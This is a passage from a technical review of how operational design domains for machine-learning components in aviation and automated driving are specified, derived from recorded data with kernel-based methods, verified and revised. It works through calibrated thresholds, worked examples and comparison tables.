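Next, the researchers drew a diagram of everything involved in an encounter and how it is connected. The diagram showed that the OD was missing the pilot's reaction time. They set this parameter to zero, as earlier studies had. At the highest closing rate, however, two aircraft lose more than 800 feet of separation while a pilot takes five seconds to respond. The procedure identified an important parameter but could not guarantee that its value would be realistic.

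The operational design domain (ODD) for HCAS lists 18 attributes. An earlier ODD for a similar system, from the European research project MLEAP, lists six. The MLEAP version does not specify the type of aircraft, so a dataset made up entirely of helicopters could still comply. Werner and colleagues judged that they had fully met 72% of the requirements they took from EASA's objectives and partly met the rest.

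One gap is in the distributions that EASA requires. Werner and colleagues could give these only for parameters with a single fixed value. The others have to wait until the data are collected, so even a domain specified in advance is incomplete until then.

The researchers also recommend searching existing datasets for attributes the experts missed. They warn against generating the ODD from such a dataset alone, because the dataset may not fully represent the conditions of use. They found EASA's text unclear on whether developers may define an ODD from collected data, and assumed the ODD has to come from the requirements.

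### Relations that experts miss

Werner and colleagues write their ODD as a table, which they acknowledge cannot express conditions that involve several parameters or change over time. A more expressive format would solve this, but only for conditions that somebody already knows about.

The 16 attributes in the VCAS domain form 120 candidate pairs and 560 candidate groups of three. Experts can dismiss most of these at a glance, at least in collision avoidance.

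Weather is much harder to specify in advance. Suppose a car's ODD allows light rain and temperatures down to −5 °C. The car may cope well with either, but light rain on a frozen road turns to ice. Most engineers would anticipate that, but fewer would think of low sun on a road still wet from a shower, and fewer still could say what sun angle and how much water would make the glare hide lane markings from the camera. Werner and colleagues excluded adverse weather, which kept their example manageable but left the framework untested on the kind of problem where writing the domain first is weakest. A landing system or a delivery van that excluded adverse weather would be of little use.

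A missing relation has much the same effect as a missing parameter. A condition that the relation would have identified still falls within every parameter's range, so developers have no reason to remove it from the ODD or collect extra data on it. EASA wants experts to review the dependencies between parameters, but the reviewers may well miss the same ones as the people who wrote the ODD.

*Road Vehicles* accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything a vehicle may meet, and calls for a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle leaves its ODD. This only helps if the vehicle detects that it has left. On the frozen road, the rain gauge and thermometer readings would both be within their limits, so neither would trigger the manoeuvre.

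## How a domain is derived from data already collected

Recorded data can reveal relations between conditions that experts miss. Suppose a delivery company's drivers stay at home when rain falls on frozen roads. The company's records will contain many cold, dry days and many mild, wet ones, but hardly any that are both cold and wet. An algorithm that fits the domain closely to these records will leave that combination out, even though nobody wrote a rule about ice. Given flight records, it would likewise leave out an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet.

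### The case for starting from data

Critics of safety by design object that a complete specification is lacking, and this problem affects the domain too. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), engineers usually turn to machine learning because they cannot specify the operational domain well. If so, they usually cannot meet a requirement to define the complete domain before collecting data. This argument is more convincing for relations between conditions than for their ranges. For example, engineers who cannot say exactly when glare will blind a camera can still state that the camera is for daytime use.

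Records also show how conditions combine in real operation, and they supply the distributions that Werner and colleagues mostly had to leave blank. Christensen and colleagues intend the method in *Defining Operational Conditions* partly for fields with little or no expert knowledge, where there may be no good draft to correct.

A company can compute a domain only from the data it chose to record. The abstract of the conference talk *Data-driven discovery to understand Operational Domains and adapt Operational Design Domain definitions* (Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo, 2026) gives road-level and lane-level data as examples. A carmaker that logged only the type of road cannot derive a limit on lane width.

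Empty regions are harder to interpret. A combination of conditions may be missing because it is physically impossible, because operators avoid it, or because nobody happened to record it. The data look the same in all three cases, so a domain derived from them excludes the combination even if the system needs to handle it, as in an emergency descent that no aircraft in the fleet has yet had to make.

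### Simpler ways to draw the boundary

Deriving a domain means turning a finite set of recorded points into a region. The simplest choice is the convex hull, which in two dimensions is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the hull's main fault with data that all lie on a circle, where the hull includes the whole of the empty middle. Operating data often have such holes. A single bad record can also stretch the hull. If somebody types an altitude of 30,000 feet instead of 3,000, the hull includes everything between that point and the rest of the data.

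With many parameters, the hull also excludes too much. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) argues that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the hull of any dataset of realistic size. To prevent this, the number of samples would have to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A hull around raw camera images would therefore reject nearly every new image. VCAS avoids this problem because it has only a handful of inputs, but the holes are still a problem for it.

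Kernel density estimation deals with holes. It places a small bump, called a kernel, on each recorded point and averages the bumps:

f(x) = (1/N) Σ K(x − xᵢ)

where N is the number of points and K is the shape of the bump. The domain is wherever f exceeds some cutoff. It can have gaps, and it can consist of several separate pieces. Schultz and colleagues use a kernel that drops to exactly zero beyond a certain distance, its bandwidth, so a condition far from all the data gets a density of zero.

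Using a single bandwidth throughout a kernel density estimate works poorly when some conditions are much more common than others. A bandwidth wide enough to join a few scattered recordings of steep approaches will extend the domain well past the edge of the densely recorded cruise data. Density also measures how common a condition is, but a domain should include rare conditions that the system has to handle. An airline may have thousands of hours of cruise for every minute of flight with a failed engine, so the failed-engine data will have a very low density, and a density cutoff could easily remove them.

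Density estimates also get worse quickly as parameters are added, as Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015), in *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation*, note. They prefer the one-class support vector machine, which estimates only the edge of the data. It uses a kernel to map the records into an abstract space and finds a flat boundary there that separates them from the origin. In the original space, this boundary becomes a curve around the data:

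Σ γᵢ K(x, xᵢ) ≥ ρ

The weights γᵢ and the cutoff ρ come from an optimisation that gives most records a weight of zero. The user sets ν, the maximum share of records left outside. With 1,000 records and ν = 0.05, at most 50 can fall outside.

The result depends heavily on the width of the kernel. A narrow kernel draws the boundary tightly around individual records, and a wide one blurs it. Developers usually choose such settings by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that makes the fewest errors on data they held back. *Model Selection for Anomaly Detection* (2017) explains that this fails here because there are no examples from outside the domain, so developers cannot count how many outside points the boundary wrongly includes. *One-Class Classification* (2013), a review, reports that a closely related version of the method starts to reject valid points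 in sparse regions when the density of the data varies a lot.

Thomas and colleagues found a simple dataset for which no kernel width gave a good approximation of the region holding 95% of the data. They got better results by fitting the curve to one part of the records and setting the cutoff with another. Their method for choosing the width requires estimating the region's volume from random points, so they advise against using it with more than about ten parameters.

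### One kernel for each record

Christensen and colleagues also use kernels and a cutoff set on separate data, but they change how the kernels combine and how wide each one is. Their algorithm starts with records labelled as in-domain and sets some of them aside at random as a calibration set for the final step.

The algorithm then removes duplicates from the rest. An aircraft that flies level for ten minutes, for example, may produce hundreds of nearly identical records, which add no new conditions. The algorithm divides the space into cells as fine as the recording system's resolution, such as 25 feet for altitude, and keeps the record closest to the average of each occupied cell. It stores the number of merged records separately. The calibration set keeps its duplicates because the frequencies matter there.

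Each remaining record becomes an anchor, with its own Gaussian (bell-shaped) kernel:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / vᵢₖ)

Here xₖ is the value of parameter k in the condition being scored, xᵢₖ is its value at anchor i, and vᵢₖ is the kernel's variance, which sets its width along that parameter. The kernel equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The affinity of a condition combines all N kernels:

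α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) (1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

If two anchors each contribute 0.8 and the others nothing, the affinity is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. More anchors can raise the affinity, up to a maximum of 1, but never lower it. The affinity at an anchor is always 1, however many records the dataset contains of other conditions, so the method avoids density estimation's bias against rare conditions. A single faulty record also gets an affinity of 1, so the method depends on the data having been cleaned and labelled correctly.

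The widths depend on how close together the anchors are. Let d be the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour, and dᵢₖ the distance from anchor i to its own nearest neighbour, measured along parameter k. The variance is

vᵢₖ = (κ − λ) exp(−dᵢₖ / d) + λ

with κ = d² ln N and λ = κ e⁻¹⁰. The largest possible variance, κ, goes to anchors with very close neighbours. The tiny floor, λ, keeps the calculation numerically stable. Isolated anchors get much narrower kernels. Statisticians who estimate densities often do the reverse and widen the kernels where data are sparse, which gives a smoother estimate. Here a lone record counts as weak evidence about the conditions around it.

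Each kernel can be stretched along the parameter axes but not tilted. If safe relative altitudes rise steadily with the time left, a tilted kernel would follow that slope better. But tilted kernels would need n² numbers for every anchor, where n is the number of parameters. Christensen and colleagues accept the loss of accuracy to keep the method simpler and reduce computation.

### An example with five records

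Suppose there is one parameter and the anchors are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6. The distances to the nearest neighbour are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3, so the median d is 1. With five anchors, κ = ln 5 = 1.609. The variances are

anchors 0 to 3: 1.609 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.592

anchor 6: 1.609 × e⁻³ ≈ 0.080

At 1.5, the anchors at 1 and 2 each contribute exp(−0.25 / 1.184) = 0.81. Those at 0 and 3 each contribute 0.15, and the anchor at 6 practically nothing. The affinity is

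1 − 0.19² × 0.85² ≈ 0.97

The point 4.5 lies halfway between 3 and 6. The anchor at 3 contributes 0.15 and the narrow kernel at 6 contributes less than one millionth, so the affinity is about 0.15. The table compares the convex hull, which runs from 0 to 6, with a domain whose threshold is 0.5.

| Condition | Affinity | Data-derived domain | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.84 | Inside | Outside |
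| 1.5 | 0.97 | Inside | Inside |
| 4.5 | 0.15 | Outside | Inside |
| 5.0 | 0.04 | Outside | Inside |
| 5.8 | 0.78 | Inside | Inside |

The data-derived domain has two pieces, from about −0.94 to 3.94 and from 5.67 to 6.33. It leaves out the gap that the hull covers, but extends almost one unit past the outermost records of the dense group. If there were a physical limit at 0, the domain would cross it.

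The example also shows why duplicates must be removed. If the record at 6 appeared twice, each copy would have a neighbour at distance zero, and the algorithm would treat the most isolated point in the dataset as the most densely supported. The variance at 6 would rise from 0.080 to 1.79 and the affinity at 4.5 from 0.15 to 0.82, which would put the gap inside the domain.

### Samples known to lie outside

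Sometimes the data include conditions labelled as out-of-domain, perhaps because a test went wrong there. A Gaussian kernel never reaches zero, so the method limits the affinity of these samples to an upper bound ξ. The algorithm finds the out-of-domain sample with the highest affinity and the kernel that contributes most to that affinity, then multiplies the kernel's variance by a fixed factor below 1. It repeats this until every out-of-domain sample has an affinity of at most ξ.

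In the five-record example, suppose a test at 4 failed, and the engineers choose ξ = 0.1 and a factor of 0.5. The affinity at 4 starts at 0.45, mostly from the anchor at 3. Halving that anchor's variance lowers the affinity to 0.21, and halving it again lowers it to 0.07, which is below ξ, so the algorithm stops. The edge of the domain has moved from 3.94 to about 3.51, which excludes a condition at 3.7 even though nobody tested it. The kernel has also shrunk on its other side, where the affinity at 2.5 falls from 0.97 to 0.91.

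Christensen and colleagues prove that this procedure ends after a finite number of steps if no record carries both labels. It guarantees a low affinity only at the labelled samples, so the researchers also want experts to write down the exclusions they know about.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold of 0.5 in the example was arbitrary. In practice, the method computes the threshold from the calibration set. Engineers choose a false-exclusion budget, the share of valid future conditions they are willing to reject.

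Suppose there are 99 calibration records and the budget is 5%. The algorithm scores all 99 with the finished kernels, including any it has shrunk, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. It then computes

k = 0.05 × (99 + 1) = 5

With 99 in-domain records and a budget of 5%, the method multiplies the budget by 100, one more than the number of records, to get k = 5 (rounding down if necessary), and takes the fifth-lowest score as the threshold. A future in-domain record from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest five, so the chance is at most 5 in 100. This holds whatever the shape of the data, but k must be at least 1, which requires at least 19 records for a budget of 5% and at least 999 for 0.1%.

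The algorithm ranks the records by −ln(1 − α) instead of the affinity α itself. This gives the same order but keeps differences that a computer would otherwise round away. In the full VCAS dataset, with 622,110 anchors, calculating α directly gave exactly 1 for 26.3% of the evaluated samples.

The guarantee assumes that future conditions resemble the calibration set. An airline that calibrates on summer flights has no guarantee for winter flights. Even within one season, a random split can break the assumption. If the records are one second apart, the split puts neighbouring seconds of the same flight among both the anchors and the calibration records. The calibration records then lie unusually close to anchors, and a new flight's records will probably fall below the threshold more often than the budget allows. Holding back whole flights for calibration would be a fairer test.

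It also limits only false exclusion. A threshold of zero would satisfy any budget because it would never reject a valid condition, but it would also accept every invalid one. For a safety argument, accepting an unsafe condition is usually the worse mistake. The method's protection against this comes from the labelled out-of-domain samples and from how closely the kernels follow the data.

### What the researchers proved

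An authority reviewing a computed domain will want to know that others can reproduce it. Given the same inputs, the algorithm produces the same domain, because it sorts the records and breaks ties by fixed rules. The order of the records in the file makes no difference beyond rounding errors. The calibration split and an optional step that keeps only some of the anchors use random selection, so the engineers record the random seed to let others repeat both.

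The domain also doesn't depend on the units used. If the five records were converted from kilometres to metres, every distance would grow by a factor of 1,000 and every variance by a factor of a million, so the affinities would stay the same. A simpler version, with κ fixed at 1 and dᵢₖ not divided by d, did not have this property. In kilometres, its kernels would overlap much as before, but in metres, each would be about 7 millimetres wide, leaving gaps between the anchors. When only some parameters change units, say altitude but not time, the domain stays the same if the engineers first rescale each parameter to a common range and convert the limits used for rescaling along with the data.

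Christensen and colleagues call two ODDs similar if they produce the same outputs everywhere except on a set of inputs with zero volume. They prove that, for any fixed threshold strictly between 0 and 1, the computed ODD becomes similar to the true one in the limit, meaning that the total volume of inputs on which the two disagree shrinks to zero as the number of records grows.

The calibrated widths are essential to the proof. A condition outside the true domain can pick up a small contribution from each of thousands of anchors, and these add up. If κ stays fixed, the researchers can only guarantee that the computed domain extends no further than

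√(2κ ln(N / ζ))

beyond the true one, where ζ is the threshold. This distance grows as data accumulate. For κ = 1 and ζ = 0.5, it is 3.3 with 100 anchors and 4.5 with 10,000. With the calibrated widths, κ shrinks as the gaps between anchors close. In two dimensions, going from 100 to 10,000 anchors makes the typical gap about ten times smaller, and the guaranteed distance falls to about a fifth.

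The theorem requires at least two parameters, so it does not cover the five-record example. It also assumes that the records are independent and spread uniformly throughout a bounded domain with a reasonably regular edge. Real operations rarely meet these conditions. Aircraft spend most of their time in cruise, and consecutive records from one flight are closely related. If drivers never go out on icy roads, recording more trips will not fill that gap. The theorem shows that the method does not distort well-sampled data in the long run, but it does not establish how many records are enough. It also applies only to the domain before any shrinking for out-of-domain samples.

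### What people still decide

Christensen and colleagues describe the method as fully automatic "given documented assurance inputs". Engineers supply these inputs, including the labels, the resolution of the recording system, the false-exclusion budget and the size of the calibration set. They also choose ξ, the highest affinity allowed at an out-of-domain sample. The idea for this bound comes from aviation's Development Assurance Levels, which require more rigorous development where a failure would be more serious but do not set a value for ξ. The constants in the width formula are the researchers' own defaults.

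People also decide which parameters to include. If the recordings leave out air temperature, as the designers did in Kaakai and colleagues' take-off example, the domain computed from them will leave it out too.

Some parameters fit poorly into a distance-based method. The previous advisory in VCAS is one of nine categories. The researchers number these from 0 to 8 and treat neighbouring numbers as one unit apart, on the grounds that they stand for similar commands. HCAS uses angles. Bearings of 179° and −179° are only two degrees apart, but the kernels treat them as 358 degrees apart, so records on one side of the line directly behind the aircraft lend no support to conditions on the other.

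The intruder's vertical rate was zero in every VCAS record. A parameter that never varies has no spread from which to set a width, so the researchers left it out of the calculation. The affinity therefore doesn't depend on vertical rate, and an intruder climbing at 3,000 feet per minute gets the same score as one in level flight, even though the data contain no climbing intruders. To exclude climbing intruders, somebody has to add the condition "intruder in level flight" by hand.

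### Other ways to use recordings

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, September 2026) proposes an alternative in which experts describe the relations and algorithms do the calculation. It starts from a problem with testing. Suppose a network recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy will be 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. In Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, the figure would be 90.7%. A claim about accuracy within a domain therefore means little unless the domain includes how often each condition occurs. The kernel-based affinity omits these frequencies because its algorithm removes repeated records before placing the kernels.

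Wiesbrock asks experts how often each value of a parameter occurs on its own, and for simple functions that describe how parameters depend on each other, such as summer being warmer than winter. Algorithms then calculate the probabilities of all the combinations and store them as a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probabilities at each node depend on the nodes before it. Writing such a network by hand soon becomes unmanageable, because a parameter that depends on four others with four values each needs a table with 4⁴ = 256 rows, and adding a value to any of those four means revising the table. Wiesbrock demonstrates the approach on automatic trains.

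Experts may be unable to state the exact relation between season, temperature and fog, but they can often describe the trend. This partly answers the view of Christensen and colleagues that relations involving weather are almost impossible to define beforehand. Experts can still forget a dependency altogether. Comparing the finished model with real statistics, as Wiesbrock suggests, might reveal the omission.

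Other methods define the domain as the conditions in which a system performs well. *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features* (Salvi, Weiss and Trapp, 2024) describes a method for finding the conditions in which a driving feature meets its requirements. The method helps engineers write these conditions as readable conditional statements and update them after the feature goes into service. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp tried it on a lane-change assistant. An expert can challenge such statements more easily than a score computed from half a million kernels.

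Schultz and colleagues, who predict the properties of materials, keep the density estimate but learn its cutoff from a model's errors. In one version, they label a test sample as reliable, and so in-domain, if the model predicts it better than guessing the average would. They then choose the cutoff that best balances accepting many reliable samples against accepting few unreliable ones. This ties the cutoff to prediction error, which data density alone does not do, but the chosen cutoff can be too loose for safety. For one model of superconductors, it accepted practically every sample, although 38% of those it accepted were unreliable. They advise users in that position to choose a stricter cutoff.

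## The case for revising the domain after the model has been trained

Engineers can define an ODD from experts' advice or recordings before they train a model, but the model may not work throughout that domain. A runway detector might fail over snow even though the experts listed snow and the recordings contain plenty of it. Some researchers therefore want engineers to revisit the domain after training. Engineers can examine the model to find out where it works, or plan a cycle of revisions from the start.

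### The domain a model actually has

Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that a machine-learning component's actual domain differs from the one people write down for it. People describe road layouts, markings and weather, but a network receives arrays of numbers.

The argument starts with a comparison to ordinary equipment. If a machine has a permitted temperature range, its makers built the parts to work in that range, a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves it, and the operator understands the limit much as the designers did. None of this is true of a neural network. Its performance is highly uncertain even inside the domain its developers intended, and it does not understand the context it works in.

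Ryan and McDermid give the example of a photograph of street art on a building, which the object detector YOLOv5 labelled as a bus. Someone writing an ODD would probably list the scene as a city street and have no reason to treat the painted wall as a special condition. A single photograph cannot show how common such mistakes are. Ryan and McDermid also cite a fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated car failed to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

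*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* notes that the limits of a system's operational design domain (ODD) do not always match the limits in the data that matter to the model. For a landing camera, rain is a condition of the whole system, while image contrast is a property of the data. Contrast may remain intact in light rain but be ruined by low sun on a dry runway.

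Ryan and McDermid think that a tighter written domain, more edge-case tests and more training data will at best "plug a few more holes", and may create false confidence. They propose a different use of the effort:

1. Design the model with the human-written domain.
2. Interrogate the trained model to find where its actual domain differs.
3. Refine the written domain and use it for further safety analysis.
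4. Look for a system-level remedy for each gap. Retrain only if the risk is severe enough and no other remedy would work better.
5. In operation, monitor for the actual domain, without assuming that fog or rain troubles the network as much as it troubles people.

For the painted bus, checking the object's depth with a laser scanner might be cheaper than collecting thousands of photographs of murals.

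Ryan and McDermid admit that they are "unsure how feasible such an approach would be". Engineers would have to translate a network's internal representation into conditions that a safety analyst can use, and decide whether a brief departure from the domain is tolerable. Retraining can also move the boundary. A model retrained to handle murals may do worse on real buses, and the safety analysis then needs updating too. Their short position paper proposes a direction for research and reports no experiment.

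### Computing where a network meets a requirement

For small networks, software can already do part of this analysis. Reluplex and similar tools check a region of inputs that engineers have already chosen. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the required output and computes the region of inputs that produces it, called the preimage. Computing the preimage exactly soon becomes impractical, because the number of pieces that make it up can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. PREMAP therefore computes an inner region, where every input provably gives the required output, and an outer region, which provably contains every input that does.

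A network with one neuron is enough to show the principle. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, the output is

f(x) = 0.6 − max(x, 0)

and the requirement is f(x) ≥ 0. The true region runs from −1 to 0.6. The max function bends at 0, so the method replaces it with a straight line that never falls below it. Over this range the line is (x + 1)/2, which gives

f(x) ≥ 0.6 − (x + 1)/2 = 0.1 − x/2

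The right-hand side is at least 0 whenever x ≤ 0.2. This proves that the requirement holds from −1 to 0.2, which is three-quarters of the true region. The method then splits the range at 0. The function is linear on each half, so it needs no approximation and the proof extends to 0.6. Real networks need many more splits, and the result is a set of separate polytopes.

A forerunner of PREMAP, *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), applied the inner approximation to nine VCAS networks with 21 hidden neurons each. The required output was a score for the first advisory, "clear of conflict", at least as high as the scores for the other eight. On the first six networks, the method covered 90% to 92% of the region with 10 to 18 polytopes, in 9 to 18 seconds. The exact calculation took about 1 hour 45 minutes per network and produced 49 to 253 polytopes.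 PREMAP has since roughly halved the computing time for the same precision.

These polytopes show where a network advises "clear of conflict", but not where that advice is safe. To draw a domain boundary, engineers also need a requirement derived from the hazards, such as that the system must never give this advisory in encounters where a near collision is imminent. If the outer region doesn't overlap those encounters, the network meets the requirement everywhere. If it does, engineers can divide the overlap further, find the part where the network actually fails, and remove that part from the network's domain.

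Some inputs remain undecided because the proof was too coarse. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) describes a method that splits a domain into smaller and smaller boxes and leaves out any box still undecided at the smallest size. This is cautious, but it excludes some conditions in which the network works.

### Boundaries that people can use

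A proved region is most useful if engineers can relate its boundary to operating conditions. In VCAS, a boundary might be a relative altitude of 900 feet, which a pilot can understand and an instrument can measure. For a camera-based system, the boundary would be a set of inequalities over perhaps a million pixel values, from which nobody could tell whether the aircraft may land in fog.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts from conditions that experts have already named, for example in an ODD. A general-purpose image model labels each test image along these dimensions, and an algorithm searches their combinations for groups on which the model under test does badly. The method recovered human-understandable weaknesses in synthetic and real datasets and found systematic weaknesses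 in several publicly available vision models. It partly provides the translation that Ryan and McDermid want, but only along the dimensions the experts supplied, so it would not single out murals unless someone had listed pictures on walls.

Engineers also have to decide which errors matter. If a car mistakes an animal crossing the road for a pedestrian and stops, the mistake causes no hazard. If engineers limited the operating domain to conditions in which the detector makes no errors, they would exclude many in which the car is safe. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) presents a method that searches driving scenarios and component behaviours together for combinations at the boundary between safe and hazardous operation.

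Adding requirements generally shrinks the operating domain, because the system must meet all of them in every condition the domain includes. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) defines a "competence envelope" as the region where a model's predictions are reliable and its explanations of them are faithful. In the settings tested, researchers could locate the edge of this envelope, whereas a gradual decline would have made any cutoff partly arbitrary. The envelope is measured against stresses such as drifting or contaminated data, so the result does not establish that weather or lighting limits have equally clear edges.

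### Planned iteration

Engineers can plan for these discoveries. They specify a domain, collect data, train a model and look for gaps, then either narrow the domain or gather more data and train again.

EASA allows for such revision in its 2024 concept paper, which describes the OD as "further refined during the learning process" through the ODD of the AI component. Developers may narrow the ODD to suit the model, and EASA suggests that they could stop iterating once the model or component meets certain performance requirements. It expects even more iteration for unsupervised learning, where the data have no labels to help identify the ODD's parameters. Developers still start, however, from a domain that they have derived from the intended use.

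Whether to narrow the domain or collect more data depends on where the model performs poorly. Suppose the runway display is unreliable in heavy rain. If heavy rain affects 2% of planned approaches, excluding it may be cheaper than months of flights in bad weather. If it affects 20%, excluding it would remove much of the display's value. Excluding heavy rain also requires the aircraft to detect it reliably, while more data will help only if the runway is still visible in the camera images.

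Each revision of the operational design domain (ODD) changes what the dataset has to contain. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) proposes a way to keep the dataset and the ODD consistent. Engineers first describe the ODD in ordinary language, then identify its dimensions, such as road type and weather, and write it formally as a set of scenarios. A scenario combines the possible movements of the vehicle and of other road users or aircraft with the surroundings. Constraints remove meaningless combinations, such as a car crossing a motorway at right angles.

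A "support function" then links each scenario to the recordings that match it. Engineers can start from the ODD to find scenarios with too few recordings or none, and to check whether the dataset represents the domain without bias. They can also start from the data to find recordings that match no scenario. They then add data for the poorly supported scenarios and remove recordings that the ODD does not need.

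If the team decides to exclude heavy rain, it can use the links to find which recordings no longer count as evidence and which remaining scenarios relied on them. Pruning needs some care because EASA accepts that training data from beyond a limit can improve a model inside it. A recording with no matching scenario may also mean that the experts forgot something. Rabe's paper is a doctoral research plan, and Rabe intends to test the process on three public driving datasets, measuring how much data it removes, how well the remainder covers the ODD, and how the model's performance changes.

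### Widening a domain in stages

Iteration can also make a domain larger. Suppose a driverless-taxi company starts with dry city streets in daylight and wants to add driving at night. Its records contain no night driving, so it has to collect some using safety drivers, closed tracks or simulation. After retraining the model, it tests it at night and again by day, because retraining may have made it worse at something it used to do well. The company carries passengers at night without a driver only after these tests.

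If the company adds rain later, it has to test rain both by day and at night. Adding motorways as well raises the number of combinations of light, weather and road type to eight, from the one it started with. The company can approve some combinations before others, such as allowing motorways only when they are dry, if its ODD format can express that rule.

A company that widens its domain in stages can discover that it has overestimated its model before passengers depend on the model in the new conditions. If it instead launches with a broad domain and narrows it after failures, it has already exposed people to the conditions it removes.

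*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) proposes extending EASA's W-shaped process so that developers re-evaluate the AI component with information from operations and improve the system's capabilities in each iteration. Operational records can show how the system behaves near its current limits, but they contain little about conditions in which it has never been allowed to operate.

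### Whether narrowing makes the result circular

If engineers may remove every condition in which a model fails, almost any model will eventually pass. They could get a poor pedestrian detector approved for the one street where it happened to work. The conclusion that it is safe inside its domain would then follow from how they chose the domain, and would be little evidence of the detector's quality.

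Chance can make a model look safer than it is when engineers choose its domain from test results. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time in each of a domain's 20 regions, but the requirement allows only 3%. Engineers run 100 tests per region and keep only the regions with three failures or fewer. Each region has about a 26% chance of passing, so they can expect to keep about five. The measured failure rate in those regions will average about 2.4%, which seems to meet the requirement, but the true rate is still 5%.

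Fresh test data can expose the error. In 500 new tests spread over the five surviving regions, the engineers should expect about 25 failures, but the requirement allows only 15. EASA warns that returning to data management or training after a failed verification may invalidate the test set, in which case developers need a new, independent one. If they narrow the domain again after seeing the new results, they will need yet another test set, which can be expensive to collect for rare conditions.

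An alternative is a guarantee that covers all the candidate domains at once. *Reference-Tail Trust* (2026), a paper on updates to deployed networks, sets out the same choice: after selecting an option with data, developers need either fresh calibration or a guarantee that holds simultaneously for every option they could have selected. For m candidate domains, a simple version requires each candidate to have

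n ≈ ln(m / 0.05) / p

tests without a failure before engineers can select it and rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence. To rule out one failure in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests with a single candidate and 7,600 with a hundred. The engineers must list the candidates before they see the results, so a boundary drawn afterwards around the failures does not qualify.

Either approach gives a fair estimate of performance in the remaining domain if the tests resemble real use, but neither shows that the boundary makes sense, so engineers should also record a reason for each change. If they exclude landings with the sun below 10 degrees because glare saturates the camera, a reviewer can check that explanation by shading the lens or testing at another airport. But if they exclude three particular runways and cannot explain why, they may only have listed the places where the model failed,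 and a fourth runway could have the same problem.

When requirements emerge during learning, EASA wants developers to send them to the safety assessment, validate them and determine their effects. For checks on whether data are representative, it also tells developers to set requirements for their statistical techniques first, to avoid "a posteriori justification or confirmation bias". Engineers could do the same for the domain by setting the pass mark and the acceptable reasons for narrowing it before they test. A written reason lets other people challenge a change, though a plausible reason can still be wrong.

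The domain can also become too small to be useful. Five independent exclusions that each rule out 10% of approaches leave 59% of them. Every exclusion also creates another boundary at which the system may have to hand over control, perhaps when the pilot is busiest. EASA asks expert reviewers to keep the OD and ODD consistent with the component's functional requirements. Developers could make this check stricter by stating at the start what share of the intended operations the final domain must include. Setting a minimum share would protect the system's usefulness, but it would not show that the system is safe in the remaining conditions.

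The safety net for VCAS avoids much of the problem. Christensen and colleagues checked every grid point, so a lucky sample could not make the result look better than it was, and the stored entries kept the failed points inside the system's domain. Developers of a camera system have no such fallback, so another sensor, a human or a safe way to stop must cover whatever they remove from the network's domain.

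## How well a domain derived from data matches the real one

The boundary of a domain computed from recordings may differ from the one engineers intended, and a condition inside it may still be dangerous. Researchers can measure the error in the boundary only if they already know the right one. In *Defining Operational Conditions*, Christensen and colleagues therefore tested their kernel-based method on invented domains with simple formulas, and on the collision-avoidance systems VCAS and HCAS, whose ranges they took from earlier work.

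### Shapes with a known boundary

Four of the invented domains have two parameters and are shaped like a square with one corner cut off, a ring, a pair of separate discs, and a banana. The fifth has five parameters. The researchers gave the method 1,000 random points from inside each domain, then scored 100,000 new points from a surrounding area twice as wide.

Precision is the share of accepted conditions that belong to the real domain, and recall is the share of the real domain's conditions that the method accepts. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, which combine the two over all thresholds. A perfect method scores 1.

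| Domain | Kernel-based method | Gaussian mixture | Kernel density estimation | Distance to nearest records | One-class support vector machine | Isolation forest | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut square | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.988 |
| Ring | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.817 | 0.918 | 0.901 |
| Two discs | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.482 |
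| Banana | 0.970 | 0.983 | 0.986 | 0.970 | 0.337 | 0.821 | 0.332 |
| Five parameters | 0.856 | 0.882 | 0.692 | 0.854 | 0.868 | 0.675 | 0.632 |

A Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a few overlapping bell-shaped clusters, beats the kernel-based method on all five tests, and ordinary density estimation beats it on the four two-dimensional shapes. However, the kernel-based method avoids the very low scores that some other methods get, such as the one-class support vector machine's 0.337 on the banana shape.

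Christensen and colleagues want a domain that others can reproduce and that respects labelled exclusions, and they do not claim to estimate density better than these other methods. The simpler method of measuring the distance to the nearest records is also reproducible, and it scores within 0.002 of theirs on every shape. On this evidence, much of what their method's extra complexity adds is the handling of exclusions.

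These scores measure how well a method ranks conditions, but engineers also have to choose where to set the domain's boundary. The next table uses a threshold of 0.5 for the kernel-based method. Overlap is the area that the computed and true domains share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

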